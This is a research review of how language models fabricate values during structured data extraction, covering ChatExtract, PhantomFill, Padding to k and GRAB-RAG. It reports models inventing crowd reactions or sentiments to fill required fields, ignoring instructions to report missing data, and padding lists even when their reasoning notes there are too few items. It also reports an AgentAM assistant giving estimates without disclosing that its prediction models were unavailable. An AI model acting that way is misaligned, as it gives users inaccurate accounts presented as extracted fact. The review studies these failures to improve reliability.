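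In a larger trial, Polak and Morgan used the method to extract critical cooling rates from 684 papers on metallic glasses. The critical cooling rate is the slowest rate at which a molten metal can cool and still become a glass. Compared with a database extracted by hand, the raw output had a precision of 76.9% and a recall of 63.1%. Most of the errors involved vague material names, ranges or limits. For example, the system recorded "<0.1" as "0.1" and "10–100" as "10". When they restricted both databases to exact compositions and single values, precision rose to 91.9% and recall to 84.2%.

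ChatExtract does not use the follow-up questions for tables in papers because the data are already organised. Without these questions, GPT-4 still reached 91% precision and 89% recall on 500 bulk modulus values from tables. They seem most useful in running text, where the model must work out what each number refers to.

### The ChatGPT Chemistry Assistant

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported even better results without follow-up questions. In *ChatGPT Chemistry Assistant for Text Mining and Prediction of MOF Synthesis*, they used GPT-3.5 to collect recipes for metal-organic frameworks (MOFs), porous crystals in which organic molecules called linkers connect metal atoms. The system filled a table with data from 228 papers, using 11 columns that included the metal source, linker, solvent, temperature and reaction time.

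To prevent invention, their prompt told the model to use only the supplied text, write "N/A" for anything missing, and ignore other procedures, such as the synthesis of the linkers. It also fixed the columns of the table. In one version, people selected the paragraphs with the recipes. In the two automated versions, the model was given a few labelled examples and first answered "Yes" or "No" to whether a paragraph described a MOF synthesis. Like Polak and Morgan's relevance filter, this step kept most irrelevant text out of the extraction prompt.

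Zheng and colleagues checked the whole output, nearly 26,000 values for about 800 compounds. All three versions had an average precision above 95% and an average recall above 90%, and the graders found no hallucinations. These results are much better than those Gougherty and Clipp got with their NA instruction. The source texts may explain part of the difference, because a recipe usually states its temperature and ingredients, while a report of a tree disease often has no infection rate.

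The model may also have filled cells that should have stayed empty, despite the absence of hallucinations. Zheng and colleagues labelled values as correct, incorrect or missed, and had no label for a correct "N/A". They counted an assignment as incorrect if the model listed an acid or base as a solvent instead of as a modulator (an additive that controls crystal growth). They don't report how many cells should have been "N/A" or how many of those the model filled, so the fabrication rate is unknown. They also did not measure the effect of the three rules by running the extraction without them.

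Some of the missed values show how hard it can be to decide when to leave a cell empty. A paper might give one recipe in full and state that related compounds were made by "similar procedures". The model usually wrote "N/A" for the solvent, temperature and time of the related compounds, and the graders counted these as misses. A chemist would copy the values from the full recipe, but the prompt told the model to use "N/A" for information the text did not provide, so its answer was defensible.

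Zheng and colleagues compared prompts with and without an abstention instruction in a closed-book test. They asked ChatGPT five questions about the metals and linkers in named compounds, 100 times each, and reported a representative answer to each. Without the instruction, ChatGPT answered two questions correctly, gave wrong answers for MOF-519 and MOF-419, and replied "I don't know" about MOF-99999, which does not exist. When they added "If you're uncertain, please reply with 'I do not know'", both wrong answers became "I don't know" and the two correct answers stayed correct. Five questions are too few to estimate how often the instruction prevents wrong answers.

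### A retest on randomly chosen papers

Later systems also questioned the model's output. Ekuma (2024), in *Dynamic In-context Learning with Conversational Models for Data Extraction*, combined prompts that suggest doubt with worked examples, including three recent extractions that the system had judged accurate. The resulting tool, PropertyExtractor, ran on GPT-4 and Gemini Pro and extracted band gaps with a precision of 96.8% and a recall of 94.7%. Ekuma estimates that about 13% of the sentences in the collected papers were relevant, compared with about 1% in Polak and Morgan's. Fewer sentences without data mean fewer chances to invent a value, so the higher precision may not come from better prompts.

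Ning, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing data extraction from materials science literature*, tested ChatExtract on papers that nobody had selected for a particular property. They drew 200 materials science papers at random and found 220 band gap values in 37 of them. The other 163 had none. They adapted the prompts and replaced GPT-4 with three open-weight models, which they ran on their own computers:

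| Model | Entries | Correct | Precision | Recall | Empty papers with a false entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 424 | 29 | 7% | 13% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52 | 25 | 48% | 11% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99 | 43 | 43% | 20% | 3% |

The last column is a fabrication rate counted by paper. Qwen2.5 returned values for only five of the 163 papers without band gaps, so most of its 56 false entries probably came from papers that did contain them. Llama 2 received the same questions but returned values for more than two-fifths of the papers without band gaps, so the questions are only useful if the model can answer them reliably.

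These precision figures are far below Polak and Morgan's, partly because Ning and colleagues scored strictly. They counted "1.4" as false if the paper gave "~1.4", and they rejected entries that named the right compound but left out a detail needed to tell its states apart.

The low recall has several causes. Polak and Morgan had found that a passage of three pieces rarely missed the information needed for a complete record. But in the random papers, 70 of the 220 values required information from different sentences, and 82 appeared in tables, which this version of ChatExtract did not read as tables. The review *Data‐Driven Materials Science for Energy‐Sustainable Applications* also warns that methods built around short groups of sentences will miss a lot of data. Even among values that appeared alone in a single sentence with their material, none of the tools that Ning and colleagues tested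 found more than a quarter.

They also pooled the false entries from ChatExtract and nine other tool variants and sorted them by cause, allowing up to two causes per entry. In 461 cases, the value was in the paper but was not a band gap. In 394, the material was in the paper but without a band gap. In 265, the material or value was not in the paper. Invention was therefore less common than misuse of what the paper contained, as Polak and Morgan's results had suggested.

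The retest did not include GPT-4 or newer models, so it does not show that ChatExtract fails with them. It also did not compare the same models with and without follow-up questions, so Polak and Morgan's experiment remains the better evidence of the questions' effect.

### Nine models and a hundred DNA probes

*Efficient and Verified Extraction of the Research Data Using LLM* (2025) examined repeated questioning as a way to extract DNA probes, short sequences that laboratories use to detect a matching stretch of DNA. Nine models extracted probes from ten real articles and one artificial article containing 100 probes. The prompts asked for sequences over several rounds, and an empty JSON record meant that the model had found nothing more.

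GLM, Gemini and Qwen found many correct probes and fabricated relatively few sequences. DeepSeek and DeepSeek-R1 also found many probes but fabricated more sequences. GPT-4o fabricated fewer but missed many real probes. Most of the fabricated sequences were real probes with letters changed or dropped, or with a repeated section expanded incorrectly.

The number of rounds had no statistically significant effect on the hallucination rate (p = 0.22). Longer reasoning before the answer did not change the hallucination rate either, but it lowered the share of probes that the models extracted correctly. By contrast, repeated requests filled nearly every empty field in Kataoka and colleagues' study, but their system repeated the request for a particular value that the model had not found, while the probe prompts requested any remaining sequences and allowed an empty answer. The artificial article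 was also full of real probes, so a test on articles without any would better show whether repeated requests lead a model to invent them.

The finished system used a Qwen model and examined every candidate sequence in its own conversation. The model received the full article again and answered a fixed series of narrow questions about the sequence. Software then checked the sequence's format, whether it used only permitted letters, and whether it matched the article's text. Of about 1,500 extracted sequences, only 208 passed. Almost all the rejected sequences failed the early checks of format and letters, so the questions alone had not produced clean data. The study estimates that searching the articles for the original versions of garbled sequences could raise the share of probes recovered to about 82%. It also proposes explicitly instructing the model to return null when it finds nothing,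 but did not test this.

Asking whether a value is present can also fail to catch a value that is more exact than its source. Chen, Xu and Cheng (2026), in *From unstructured to structured*, warn that models often turn "approximately 400 °C" into "400 °C", or record a possible intermediate compound as present. A model asked whether 400 °C appears in the passage could reasonably answer "Yes". They recommend telling the model to mark a field as "uncertain" when the text is ambiguous, but they don't report how well this works. Ning and colleagues counted 114 cases in which a tool dropped such a qualification or otherwise recorded the wrong kind of value, such as an exact number for an estimate. A separate column for "about", "less than" or "range" would let the model keep the number without overstating what the paper reported.

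## Changing only the output format: the PhantomFill experiment

Polak and Morgan measured the effect of their follow-up questions by removing them and leaving the rest of the system unchanged. In *PhantomFill*, independent researcher Usman (2026) similarly changed only the output format. Usman gave thirteen models inputs that lacked the requested information and asked for the answer as prose, as JSON with escape values, or as JSON without them. In prose, GPT-5.5 almost always replied that the information was missing. When the JSON fields were required and had no escape value, it invented an answer every time.

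### One question in three formats

The main test, published in July 2026, uses forty synthetic social media posts about subjects such as health claims, city policy and parenting. Each post has engagement counts, for example 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but no reply text. The model has to describe how people are reacting. Usman counts any concrete claim about what the crowd is saying, thinking or feeling as a fabrication.

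The post and the question stay the same in all three formats:

- Prose. The model answers in two to four sentences and is free to report that it has no replies to go on.
- JSON with escape values. Closed-vocabulary fields, such as sentiment, accept "insufficient_evidence", and text fields and lists accept null.
- JSON with required fields. The model must pick a sentiment from a fixed list, name a minimum number of themes and give a representative reaction. No field has an entry for missing data.

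In this part of the experiment, the prompt describes the schema but no software enforces it, so a model can still break the format. A program scored the JSON by checking whether the fields held concrete values, and another language model judged the prose. A second judge from a different model family agreed with the first in 93% of cases. As a control, Usman added three real replies that all pointed the same way, and the judge flagged none of the resulting answers.

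Each cell of the table shows the share of trials with a fabrication. Usman ran 40 trials per cell, except for Opus 4.8, which had 53 in each JSON format. The numbers after the open-weight models' names give their approximate size in billions of parameters:

| Model | Prose | JSON with escape values | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
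| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |

The other four open-weight models, all with 7 billion parameters or fewer, fabricated in 98 to 100% of trials whatever the format.

GPT-5.5 made one unsupported claim in its 40 prose answers. It used escape values every time they were available. With required fields, it described opinion as "mixed", for example, and listed three themes from replies it had not been given.

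### How much the format explains

Usman concludes that the form itself causes hallucination, and the evidence for GPT-5.5 is strong. The best comparison is between the two JSON formats, because they asked for the same fields and the same program scored both. The fabrication rate was 0% with escape values and 100% without them, so the cause was the missing escape values, not JSON.

The results for the other models support the claim much less. Eight of the nine open-weight models and Claude Sonnet 4.6 already fabricated in 82 to 100% of their prose answers, so a change of format could not raise their rates much. Averaged over all thirteen models, fabrication rose from 75% in prose to 85% with required fields. Without GPT-5.5, the averages are 81% and 84%. Gemma 4 e4B is the only other model with a large rise, from 65% in prose to 92% with escape values and 100% without. Haiku 4.5 fell from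 55% to 0% because it refused to fill in the required form.

Most of these models therefore invented a crowd's opinion whether or not the format let them abstain. Usman's explanation, that a model detects that it has no evidence but the form has no place to report this, fits GPT-5.5 well. It can't explain why Sonnet 4.6 described replies it hadn't been given in 98% of its prose answers.

Another weakness of the comparison with prose is that the schema requests more information. It has fields for themes and a representative reaction, while the prose prompt is only a general question about how people are reacting, so some of the extra inventions may come from the extra requests rather than the format. A prose prompt that requested the same items by name would have separated the two effects, but Usman did not include one.

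Usman also accessed the closed models through command-line coding tools, which may add their own system prompts. Usman argues that these prompts would weaken the measured effect, but they could also strengthen it, since developers of coding tools have good reason to tell models to follow formats exactly.

### Fixed lists and free text

A second test used 20 synthetic support tickets. Each ticket gave details such as the length of a call, its priority and the number of earlier contacts, along with a note that the audio had not been transcribed. GPT-5.5 again fabricated in 0% of trials in prose, 0% with escape values and 100% with required fields. Here Usman also reports which fields of the required form it filled with inventions:

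| Field | Type | Invented by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer sentiment | Fixed list | 20 of 20 |
| Main complaints | List with a minimum number of entries | 3 of 20 |
| Representative quote | Free text | 0 of 20 |

In the text field, GPT-5.5 wrote "no quote available". The sentiment field had no option for missing information, so the model picked a mood, such as "frustrated" for a high-priority ticket with three earlier contacts. GPT-5.5 invented no quotes on these tickets, although Usman writes in the abstract that it quotes customers it never heard.

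The 100% figure for the tickets therefore rests on a single field, the one where fabrication is hardest to distinguish from inference. A support manager who saw a third call about an urgent problem might also guess that the customer was frustrated, and that guess has some basis in the ticket, unlike an invented quotation. The social media posts raise the same question, since 12,400 likes are weak evidence of approval but no evidence of the themes of the replies. Usman's scoring counts all of these as fabrications, which makes it simple and repeatable but puts a reasonable guess about a mood in the same category as a made-up theme.

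Scientific fields often allow less inference. A required number field has no more room for a disclaimer than a fixed list, so a required band gap field would probably behave more like the sentiment field than the quotation field. Usman did not test number fields or scientific documents, so the size of the effect in those cases is unknown.

Results also varied with the subject. None of the three Claude models fabricated anything on the tickets in any format, even Sonnet 4.6, which had invented reactions to at least 90% of the posts. When the tickets included a transcript, GPT-5.5 and the Claude models filled in every required field correctly, so general caution doesn't explain the result. A developer who has tested a model on one kind of record should test it again on another.

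Models may also fill optional fields. *SilentProbe* (2026) tested twelve models on live web services, whose requests have named parameters like the fields of a form. One service offered twenty parameters for a task that needed three. The models filled 5.4 on average and as many as 17, some with values they had no way of knowing. When the researchers showed them only the three relevant parameters, the average dropped to exactly three. The equivalent for a data table is to leave out columns for information that the documents probably don't contain.

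### Escape values under constrained decoding

In the main test, a model could ignore the schema and reply in prose. Usman therefore repeated part of the test with constrained decoding, which prevents this, on five open-weight models (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Phi-4 14B). One schema had no escape value in its fixed lists. The other allowed "insufficient_evidence" in the two fixed lists, sentiment and level of controversy, and null for the list of themes and the reaction.

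Without escape values, the models fabricated in 98 to 100% of trials. This was almost inevitable, because any permitted sentiment counts as a fabrication. For this reason, *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026), which studies how constrained decoding affects a model's choice to use no tool, keeps an option to abstain in its grammar.

The schema with escape values is the informative test, and all five models fabricated in every trial of it. None of them used an escape value for sentiment, themes or the representative reaction. Only Qwen 2.5 (9 times) and Llama 3.1 (3 times) used one for the level of controversy, so at least two of the models could produce it.

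Usman reports 203 trials, but five models with 40 trials each make 200, and he doesn't explain the other three. The discrepancy hardly matters because the count was zero.

The data do not establish Usman's interpretation that the models abstain selectively, only where doing so loses nothing because the other fields already hold a full answer. Three of the five models never used the escape value, and controversy may have been harder for the other two to label than sentiment. A model that gives "positive" a higher probability than "insufficient_evidence" will usually write "positive" even when the schema permits both.

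The choice of models also limits the result. All five had fabricated in 82 to 100% of their prose answers, so they were the least likely to abstain in JSON. Hardware limits ruled out Gemma 4 26B, the only open-weight model that had avoided fabrication in a sizeable share of trials with escape values (16 of 40). Usman excluded Gemma 4 e4B because its output was mostly empty, even on posts with real replies. The test also omitted GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which use escape values when a prompt offers them.

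### An instruction and a schema in conflict

Usman tested a fix many developers would try, a prompt instruction that forbade the model to infer sentiment and told it to say explicitly when it had no reaction data. In an earlier version of the task, with prose output, the instruction cut fabrication from 39% to 4%.

When fields were required, four of the six models (GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 e4B and Gemma 4 26B) kept fabricating despite the instruction. Opus 4.8 rarely fabricated with or without the instruction. Phi-4's fabrication rate fell from 100% to 0% because it wrote null in every field, which the schema did not allow. Constrained decoding would have blocked those nulls.

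This part of the experiment had only ten trials per model. Fabrication in all ten is compatible with a true rate as low as 72%, so the instruction may have had a moderate effect that the test missed. The prose figures also come from a different version of the task, so the 4% and 100% rates aren't closely comparable. Whatever the true rates, if a prompt tells a model to report missing data and the schema has no entry for it, the model must violate either the prompt or the schema. A more useful test would combine the instruction with a schema that has escape values, but Usman reports no such result.

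A developer described a similar conflict on OpenAI's forum, in the thread *Structured output generating meaningless data*. The prompt told GPT-5.2 to leave all fields of an invoice at their default values if it couldn't extract meaningful data. Given empty input in OpenAI's test environment, the model filled in the invoice anyway. The developer couldn't reproduce the error through the API, so this evidence is only anecdotal. One reply suggested a schema that lets the model return either an invoice or an object labelled "insufficient_info", so that it can reject the whole document before it starts on the fields. OpenAI doesn't allow such a choice at the outermost level of a schema, so the developer has to put it inside another object.

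An instruction can also make a model add a warning but still invent values. *AgentAM* (2026) presents an assistant for laser powder bed fusion, a method of printing metal parts. The assistant normally gets its predictions from separate models, but in one test those models were unavailable. With a neutral prompt, 90% of the answers to 505 requests still gave predictions, verdicts on defects or recommended settings, and none mentioned that no model was available. With an explicit instruction, 80% of the answers disclosed this, but 70% gave estimated values anyway.

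The models invented technical numbers in these conversational answers even though there was no required field to fill. A reader of such an answer at least sees the warning next to the estimate, but the warning is lost if software copies only the number into a table.

### Refusals that break the format

Haiku 4.5 had the lowest fabrication rate with required fields because it never filled them in. In all 40 trials with posts, it wrote a paragraph explaining why it couldn't complete the form honestly. Opus 4.8 broke the format in 39 of 53 trials. A person would probably welcome these replies, but a program that expects JSON treats them as errors. Depending on how the developer handles errors, the program may stop, skip the record or ask again.

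On the tickets, Opus 4.8 refused in a better way, by returning valid JSON with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. The JSON still didn't match the requested schema, but a program can read it and set the record aside. Usman suggests that developers train language models to respond this way.

Haiku 4.5 also shows that adding escape values can backfire. When the form let it abstain field by field, it fabricated in 58% of trials. The change would have replaced 40 broken records with about 23 fabricated ones and 17 honest ones. Many developers would prefer the broken records because they are easy to detect. In the tests on posts, only GPT-5.5 with escape values had neither fabrications nor broken records.

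Usman did not run any closed model under constrained decoding, which would have prevented Haiku 4.5 from answering in prose. It is unclear whether Haiku 4.5 would then fabricate as often as Sonnet 4.6 or write something honest in the text fields.

### The debate about formats and reasoning

Researchers had already been arguing for two years about whether output formats make models worse at questions that do have an answer. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) started the debate by comparing prose with JSON, XML and YAML. On school maths problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76% in plain text, 75% when told to answer in JSON, and 49% when the prompt also specified the fields.

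On a task that asked for the last letters of several names, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always wrote the answer field before the reasoning field, so it answered before working anything out. Developers can now prevent this by listing the reasoning field first in the schema, since OpenAI's Structured Outputs follows the schema's order.

On classification tasks, by contrast, JSON mode often matched or beat the other formats. Tam and colleagues suggest that limiting the possible answers prevents some wrong choices. This fits the sentiment results in *PhantomFill*. A fixed list helps when it contains the right answer, but when the right answer is "unknown" and the list omits it, the model can't choose it.

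In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt disputed the losses in reasoning on behalf of .txt, a company that sells structured generation. One of the original JSON-mode prompts told the model to "use the tool" without mentioning JSON or the required fields. Kurt rewrote the prompts and reran the reasoning tasks with Llama 3 8B. The model scored slightly higher with enforced structure than without it: 78% against 77% on the maths problems, 77% against 73% on the last-letter task and 44% against 41% on tracking shuffled objects. The company stands to gain from this result, but it published the code, and its objection to the unequal prompts is sound.

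Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) later tried to locate the cause in *The Format Tax*, measuring the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. In six open-weight models, the request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 points for constrained decoding. Three recent closed models, including Haiku 4.5, lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format.

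*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) did find a large loss for Haiku 4.5, which fell from 89% to 52% on hard competition maths, while Sonnet 4.6 stayed at 89%. Much of the drop occurred because Haiku's long JSON answers hit the output limit, which may explain why the two studies disagree. A prose prompt that requested the same content as the JSON scored 81%. Fan also cites Yuan and colleagues, who found no causal effect of the format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

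These experiments all measured accuracy, so they can neither confirm nor refute Usman's result. A model can lose no accuracy in JSON and still invent a value for every field that should be empty. Some evidence suggests that formats change the content of answers in other ways. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) added only a clause such as "Reply with JSON only" to a prompt and found that answers became less varied. Iwanowski and Gahbler, as cited in *Using Vision Language Foundation Models to Generate Plant Simulation Configurations* (2026), reported that forcing models to produce structured output could lead them to invent objects when asked to locate things in an image.

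Lee and colleagues and Fan both recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting the model answer freely and then convert its answer to JSON. The same approach might help with missing data, because GPT-5.5 was honest in nearly all of its prose answers and a second step could turn "there is no reply data" into a null. The schema would still need to allow the null, and Usman did not test this approach.

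### Minimum list lengths on real documents

Barali and Paudel's *Padding to k* (2026), the closest follow-up to *PhantomFill*, uses real texts to study list fields for which the schema sets a minimum number of entries. They ran eight open-weight models on 558 documents, including emails, job advertisements, medical case reports and receipts, and registered their plan before the full run. Such minimums occur in practice. Of 9,542 schemas in an existing collection, 7.7% required at least one entry in a list of texts or objects, a requirement that an empty document can't meet.

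In one example, an email made a single request, asking what share of their time the recipient expected to spend on certain legal matters. The prompt asked for all the requests, but the schema required at least three. Qwen3.5-9B returned the request, a sentence about the accounting group, and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan".

The instruction to list all requests and the minimum of three can't both be met truthfully here. Barali and Paudel count the padded list as the error, because the instruction concerns the document at hand while developers write a schema before they have seen any document. The table shows their results for five conditions. The middle column covers 105 documents with nothing to extract and a minimum of one entry, which makes it a fabrication rate counted by document. The right column covers documents with fewer items than the minimum of three or five:

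| Schema and prompt | Empty documents that got an entry | Lists with too many entries |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 34.9% | 34.5% |
| Minimum shown in the prompt | 42.3% | 55.4% |
| Minimum shown, with a sentence that fewer are fine | 31.8% | 31.0% |
| Minimum enforced by constrained decoding | 82.4% | 90.1% |
| Minimum enforced, but "N/A" permitted | 30.0% | 51.0% |

Even without a minimum, the models returned something for about a third of the empty documents, so the schema caused only part of the problem, as in *PhantomFill*. Enforcing a minimum made the problem far worse. The controls confirm that the minimum was responsible, because showing it did not lengthen the lists for documents that already held enough items.

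The "N/A" option helped much more than the escape values in Usman's test of constrained decoding. It cut the share of empty documents that received an entry from 82.4% to 30.0%, while Usman's five models had fabricated every time. One likely reason is that Barali and Paudel's prompt also included the sentence "If the information is not available, use N/A." Another is that they tested models of up to 32 billion parameters. The two smallest, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-2B, barely used the option when the minimum was three or five, and both had ignored Usman's escape values. Since the sentence and the option always appeared together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

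Telling the models that fewer entries were fine removed the effect of a displayed minimum on average, but it also raised the share of true items they left out to 24.3%, from 17.0% without a minimum. For a list whose length depends on the document, omitting the minimum is simpler and avoids that loss.

Two common repairs made matters worse. In one, software sends a reply that doesn't fit the schema back to the model with an error message. When Barali and Paudel did this with lists that fell short of the minimum, the share of lists with too many entries rose from 10% to 69% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 14% to 78% for Kimi K3, a larger model on a hosted service. Many of the rejected lists had been correct. This resembles Kataoka and colleagues' experience with repeated requests for an empty field, but here the error message explicitly required more entries.

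Letting the model reason before answering did not help either. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3.5-9B listed more items than the document contained in 81 to 83% of its lists under a displayed minimum, up from 43 to 47%. In nearly nine out of ten padded answers, the reasoning contained a phrase noting that the document had too few items.

In *PhantomFill*, Usman's inputs contained nothing to copy, so the model had to invent every theme. In Barali and Paudel's documents, by contrast, about 63% of the extra entries models added when shown a minimum were real text of the wrong kind, like Alan's sign-off, and about 30% were invented. Each entry in their lists was a single piece of text. A minimum on a list of records, such as compounds with their band gaps, could lead a model to make up several values for every record it adds, but they did not test this.

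No one appears to have repeated *PhantomFill* itself, and neither study covers the strongest closed models of late 2026. Barali and Paudel tested no closed models, but they expect such models may pad less, since GPT-5.5 had invented complaints in only 3 of Usman's 20 tickets. A developer can run the conditions without constrained decoding through any provider's ordinary interface. To check a current model, they can send it a few dozen documents known to lack the requested data, once with escape values in the schema and once without.

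## A separate field for "answer" or "abstain": missing and misleading passages

The small open-weight models in Usman's experiment almost never used the escape values that the schema offered in each field. A schema can instead have a single field in which the model chooses whether to answer or abstain. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested such a field on three small models, including two from Usman's experiment. The three models abstained almost every time the supplied passages lacked the answer, but they often answered when a passage contained a false answer.

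### One question with four sets of passages

Setiawan's benchmark, GRAB-RAG, imitates retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of texts and adds the best matches to the prompt. Each question comes with five passages, in up to four versions:

- Supportive. All five passages support the correct answer, with repeats because each question has only one or two such passages.
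- Degraded. Three passages support the correct answer, and two are on a similar topic but don't contain it.
- Missing. All five passages are on a similar topic, and none contains the answer.
- Misleading. One passage contains a false answer, and the other four contain no answer.

To make the misleading passages, a program replaced the correct answer with something of the same type, such as another person, place or year. For a question about who sang "I'm gonna run away from you", it changed Tami Lynn to Anne Archer in a short biography. Setiawan checked 200 of these edits by hand and found that 13% made no sense, for example because the name of a brewery had replaced that of an empire. Leaving out the edits that made no sense did not change the overall result.

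The model had to return a decision, an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a short explanation. Constrained decoding fixed the order of the fields and allowed only "answer" or "abstain" as the decision. If no passage names the singer, a correct record could be

`{"decision": "abstain", "answer": "", "confidence": 5, "reasoning": "No passage names the singer."}`

The model therefore decides whether to abstain before it writes any part of an answer. The format allows the fields to disagree, so a model could write "abstain" and still name a singer, but software can discard that name.

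The three models were Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Setiawan took 500 questions from Natural Questions, most of which ask for a single fact, and 500 from HotpotQA, which requires facts from two passages. The program could make a clean edit for 202 of the Natural Questions questions and 330 of the HotpotQA questions. The comparison of missing and misleading passages uses only these 532.

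### What the abstention rule changed

Every prompt told the model to use only the supplied passages and listed "abstain" as a possible decision. The basic prompt gave no further guidance on abstaining. Another version added a rule to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information, and a third asked the model to reason step by step about whether they did. The table shows the share of questions that each model answered when Setiawan wanted it to abstain:

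| Model and questions | Missing, no rule | Missing, rule | Misleading, no rule | Misleading, rule | Misleading, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, Natural Questions | 26.7% | 1.0% | 81.7% | 43.1% | 25.7% |
| Phi-4-mini, HotpotQA | 3.0% | 0.0% | 30.9% | 13.6% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 3.0% | 0.0% | 82.7% | 74.3% | 74.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 3.6% | 0.9% | 47.0% | 27.9% | 30.9% |
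| Qwen2.5 7B, Natural Questions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 71.3% | 70.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HotpotQA | 0.6% | 0.0% | 27.9% | 19.4% | 18.8% |
| Average | 6.2% | 0.3% | 58.2% | 41.6% | 37.8% |

For missing passages, these figures are fabrication rates. With the rule, no model answered more than 1% of the questions in either set, although Setiawan's introduction gives a looser limit of 3%. About three quarters of the improvement came from Phi-4-mini on Natural Questions. The other models rarely answered even without the rule. The decision field and the instruction to use only the passages may have been enough to keep them from answering, but Setiawan never removed either, so the experiment can't show how much the field contributed.

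With misleading passages, the rule lowered the average from 58.2% to 41.6%. Of the answers that remained, 63% repeated the planted error, 3% were correct, and the rest were wrong in some other way.

The step-by-step prompt lowered the average a little further, mostly because of Phi-4-mini, and Setiawan concludes that reasoning adds little. A fair test of reasoning would put the explanation first, but the format put it last, so the model had to write "answer" or "abstain" before it could write out any reasoning. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the same problem in Tam and colleagues' test with the last letters of names.

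The rule also made models withhold some correct answers. With supportive passages, coverage fell from 91.7% to 79.3%. In 378 cases a model answered without the rule and abstained with it, and 173 of those answers had been correct, roughly one in nine of all the correct answers the models had given. Phi-4-mini gained the most from the rule but also lost the most coverage, which fell from 89.0% to 56.2% on Natural Questions.

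### When a passage contains a false answer

In data extraction, it is debatable whether a model should abstain on a misleading passage, because a table of what papers report should include a reported value even if the paper is wrong. The prompt limited the models to the passages, and one passage supported Anne Archer as the singer, so a model that gave this name followed its instructions. As Setiawan notes, the rule makes the model check whether the passages are sufficient, not whether they are correct. The 41.6% is therefore not a fabrication rate for extraction. The figure matters more to a pharmacist who wants the true half-life of a drug, because an abstention rule offers little protection against an incorrect source.

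With the rule, the models answered an average of 20% of the misleading questions from HotpotQA, compared with 63% of those from Natural Questions. Setiawan suggests that a false name disturbs the chain of facts that HotpotQA questions depend on. But these questions need two supporting passages, and the misleading version contains only one of them, in edited form, so the models may simply have abstained because half of the evidence was missing. The Natural Questions results are a better measure of how models respond to a false but complete answer.

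False data can also reduce abstention in larger models. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) tested whether twelve models would commit to a decision about market events. Three Claude models committed in 1.4% of cases without a panel of market data and in 40.3% with one. The rate was the same whether the figures were real or entirely fabricated. Plausible false figures are hard to recognise, but the result suggests that the models' caution depended on whether data were present, not on whether they were true.

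### Checking the answer against the model's own recall

Setiawan also tried two checks that use the model's memory to detect false passages. Both work as follows:

1. The model answers from the passages, using the prompt with the abstention rule. If it abstains, that decision is final.
2. The model answers the same question closed-book. If it abstains or gives a confidence below 50, the software keeps the answer from the passages.
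3. Otherwise, the software looks for a conflict. The comparison check abstains unless the two answers consist of nearly the same words. The contradiction check passes the recalled answer and each passage to a separate model, trained to judge whether one text contradicts another, and abstains if any passage contradicts the answer.

The last column of the table shows how many of the questions that a model had answered correctly with the rule alone were lost to the check:

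| Method | Misleading questions answered | Coverage with supportive passages | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 41.6% | 79.3% | – |
| Rule and comparison check | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Rule and contradiction check | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

Both checks cut the answers to misleading questions by about two thirds, but the comparison check also discarded half of the correct answers from good passages. The models' recall was too poor for this purpose. Closed-book, they correctly answered only 12% of the questions that had a misleading version. When they did answer, their average confidence was still 91, so the cutoff of 50 removed almost nothing, and a wrong recollection could overrule a correct passage. The contradiction check also fails if the model remembers the same wrong answer that the passage contains.

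To see how much of the loss came from poor recall, Setiawan gave the contradiction check the true answer instead of the recalled one. This test used only Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions. The loss of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 1.1%, while the share of misleading questions answered stayed at about 7%. The check can therefore work well with a reliable reference, such as a curated database. But with degraded passages, it discarded 58.3% of the correct answers, perhaps because it misclassified passages on related topics as contradictions.

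Setiawan presents both checks as diagnostic tools and does not recommend them for practical use. In scientific extraction, a recall check would also tend to remove the findings most worth recording, because a new measurement may differ from the older values a model learned in training.

### Why the same models had ignored escape values

Both experiments tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with constrained decoding that allowed them to abstain. Under these conditions, both models fabricated in every one of Usman's trials. Setiawan found that they answered at most 3.6% of questions with missing passages, even without the abstention rule, so the rule can't explain the difference.

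The format might explain the difference in results. In GRAB-RAG, the model chooses between two words before it writes anything else. In Usman's schema, it must decide whether to abstain in each field, and it can choose several plausible moods instead of "insufficient_evidence". The questions also differ. GRAB-RAG asks for facts such as a singer's name, which a passage either contains or doesn't. Usman asked how people were reacting to a post, which a model could guess from the post's subject and number of likes. The same two models had also fabricated in nearly all of their prose answers to Usman, so the format can't be the whole explanation. Every GRAB-RAG prompt also included an instruction to use only the supplied text, while Usman tested an instruction against inference separately.

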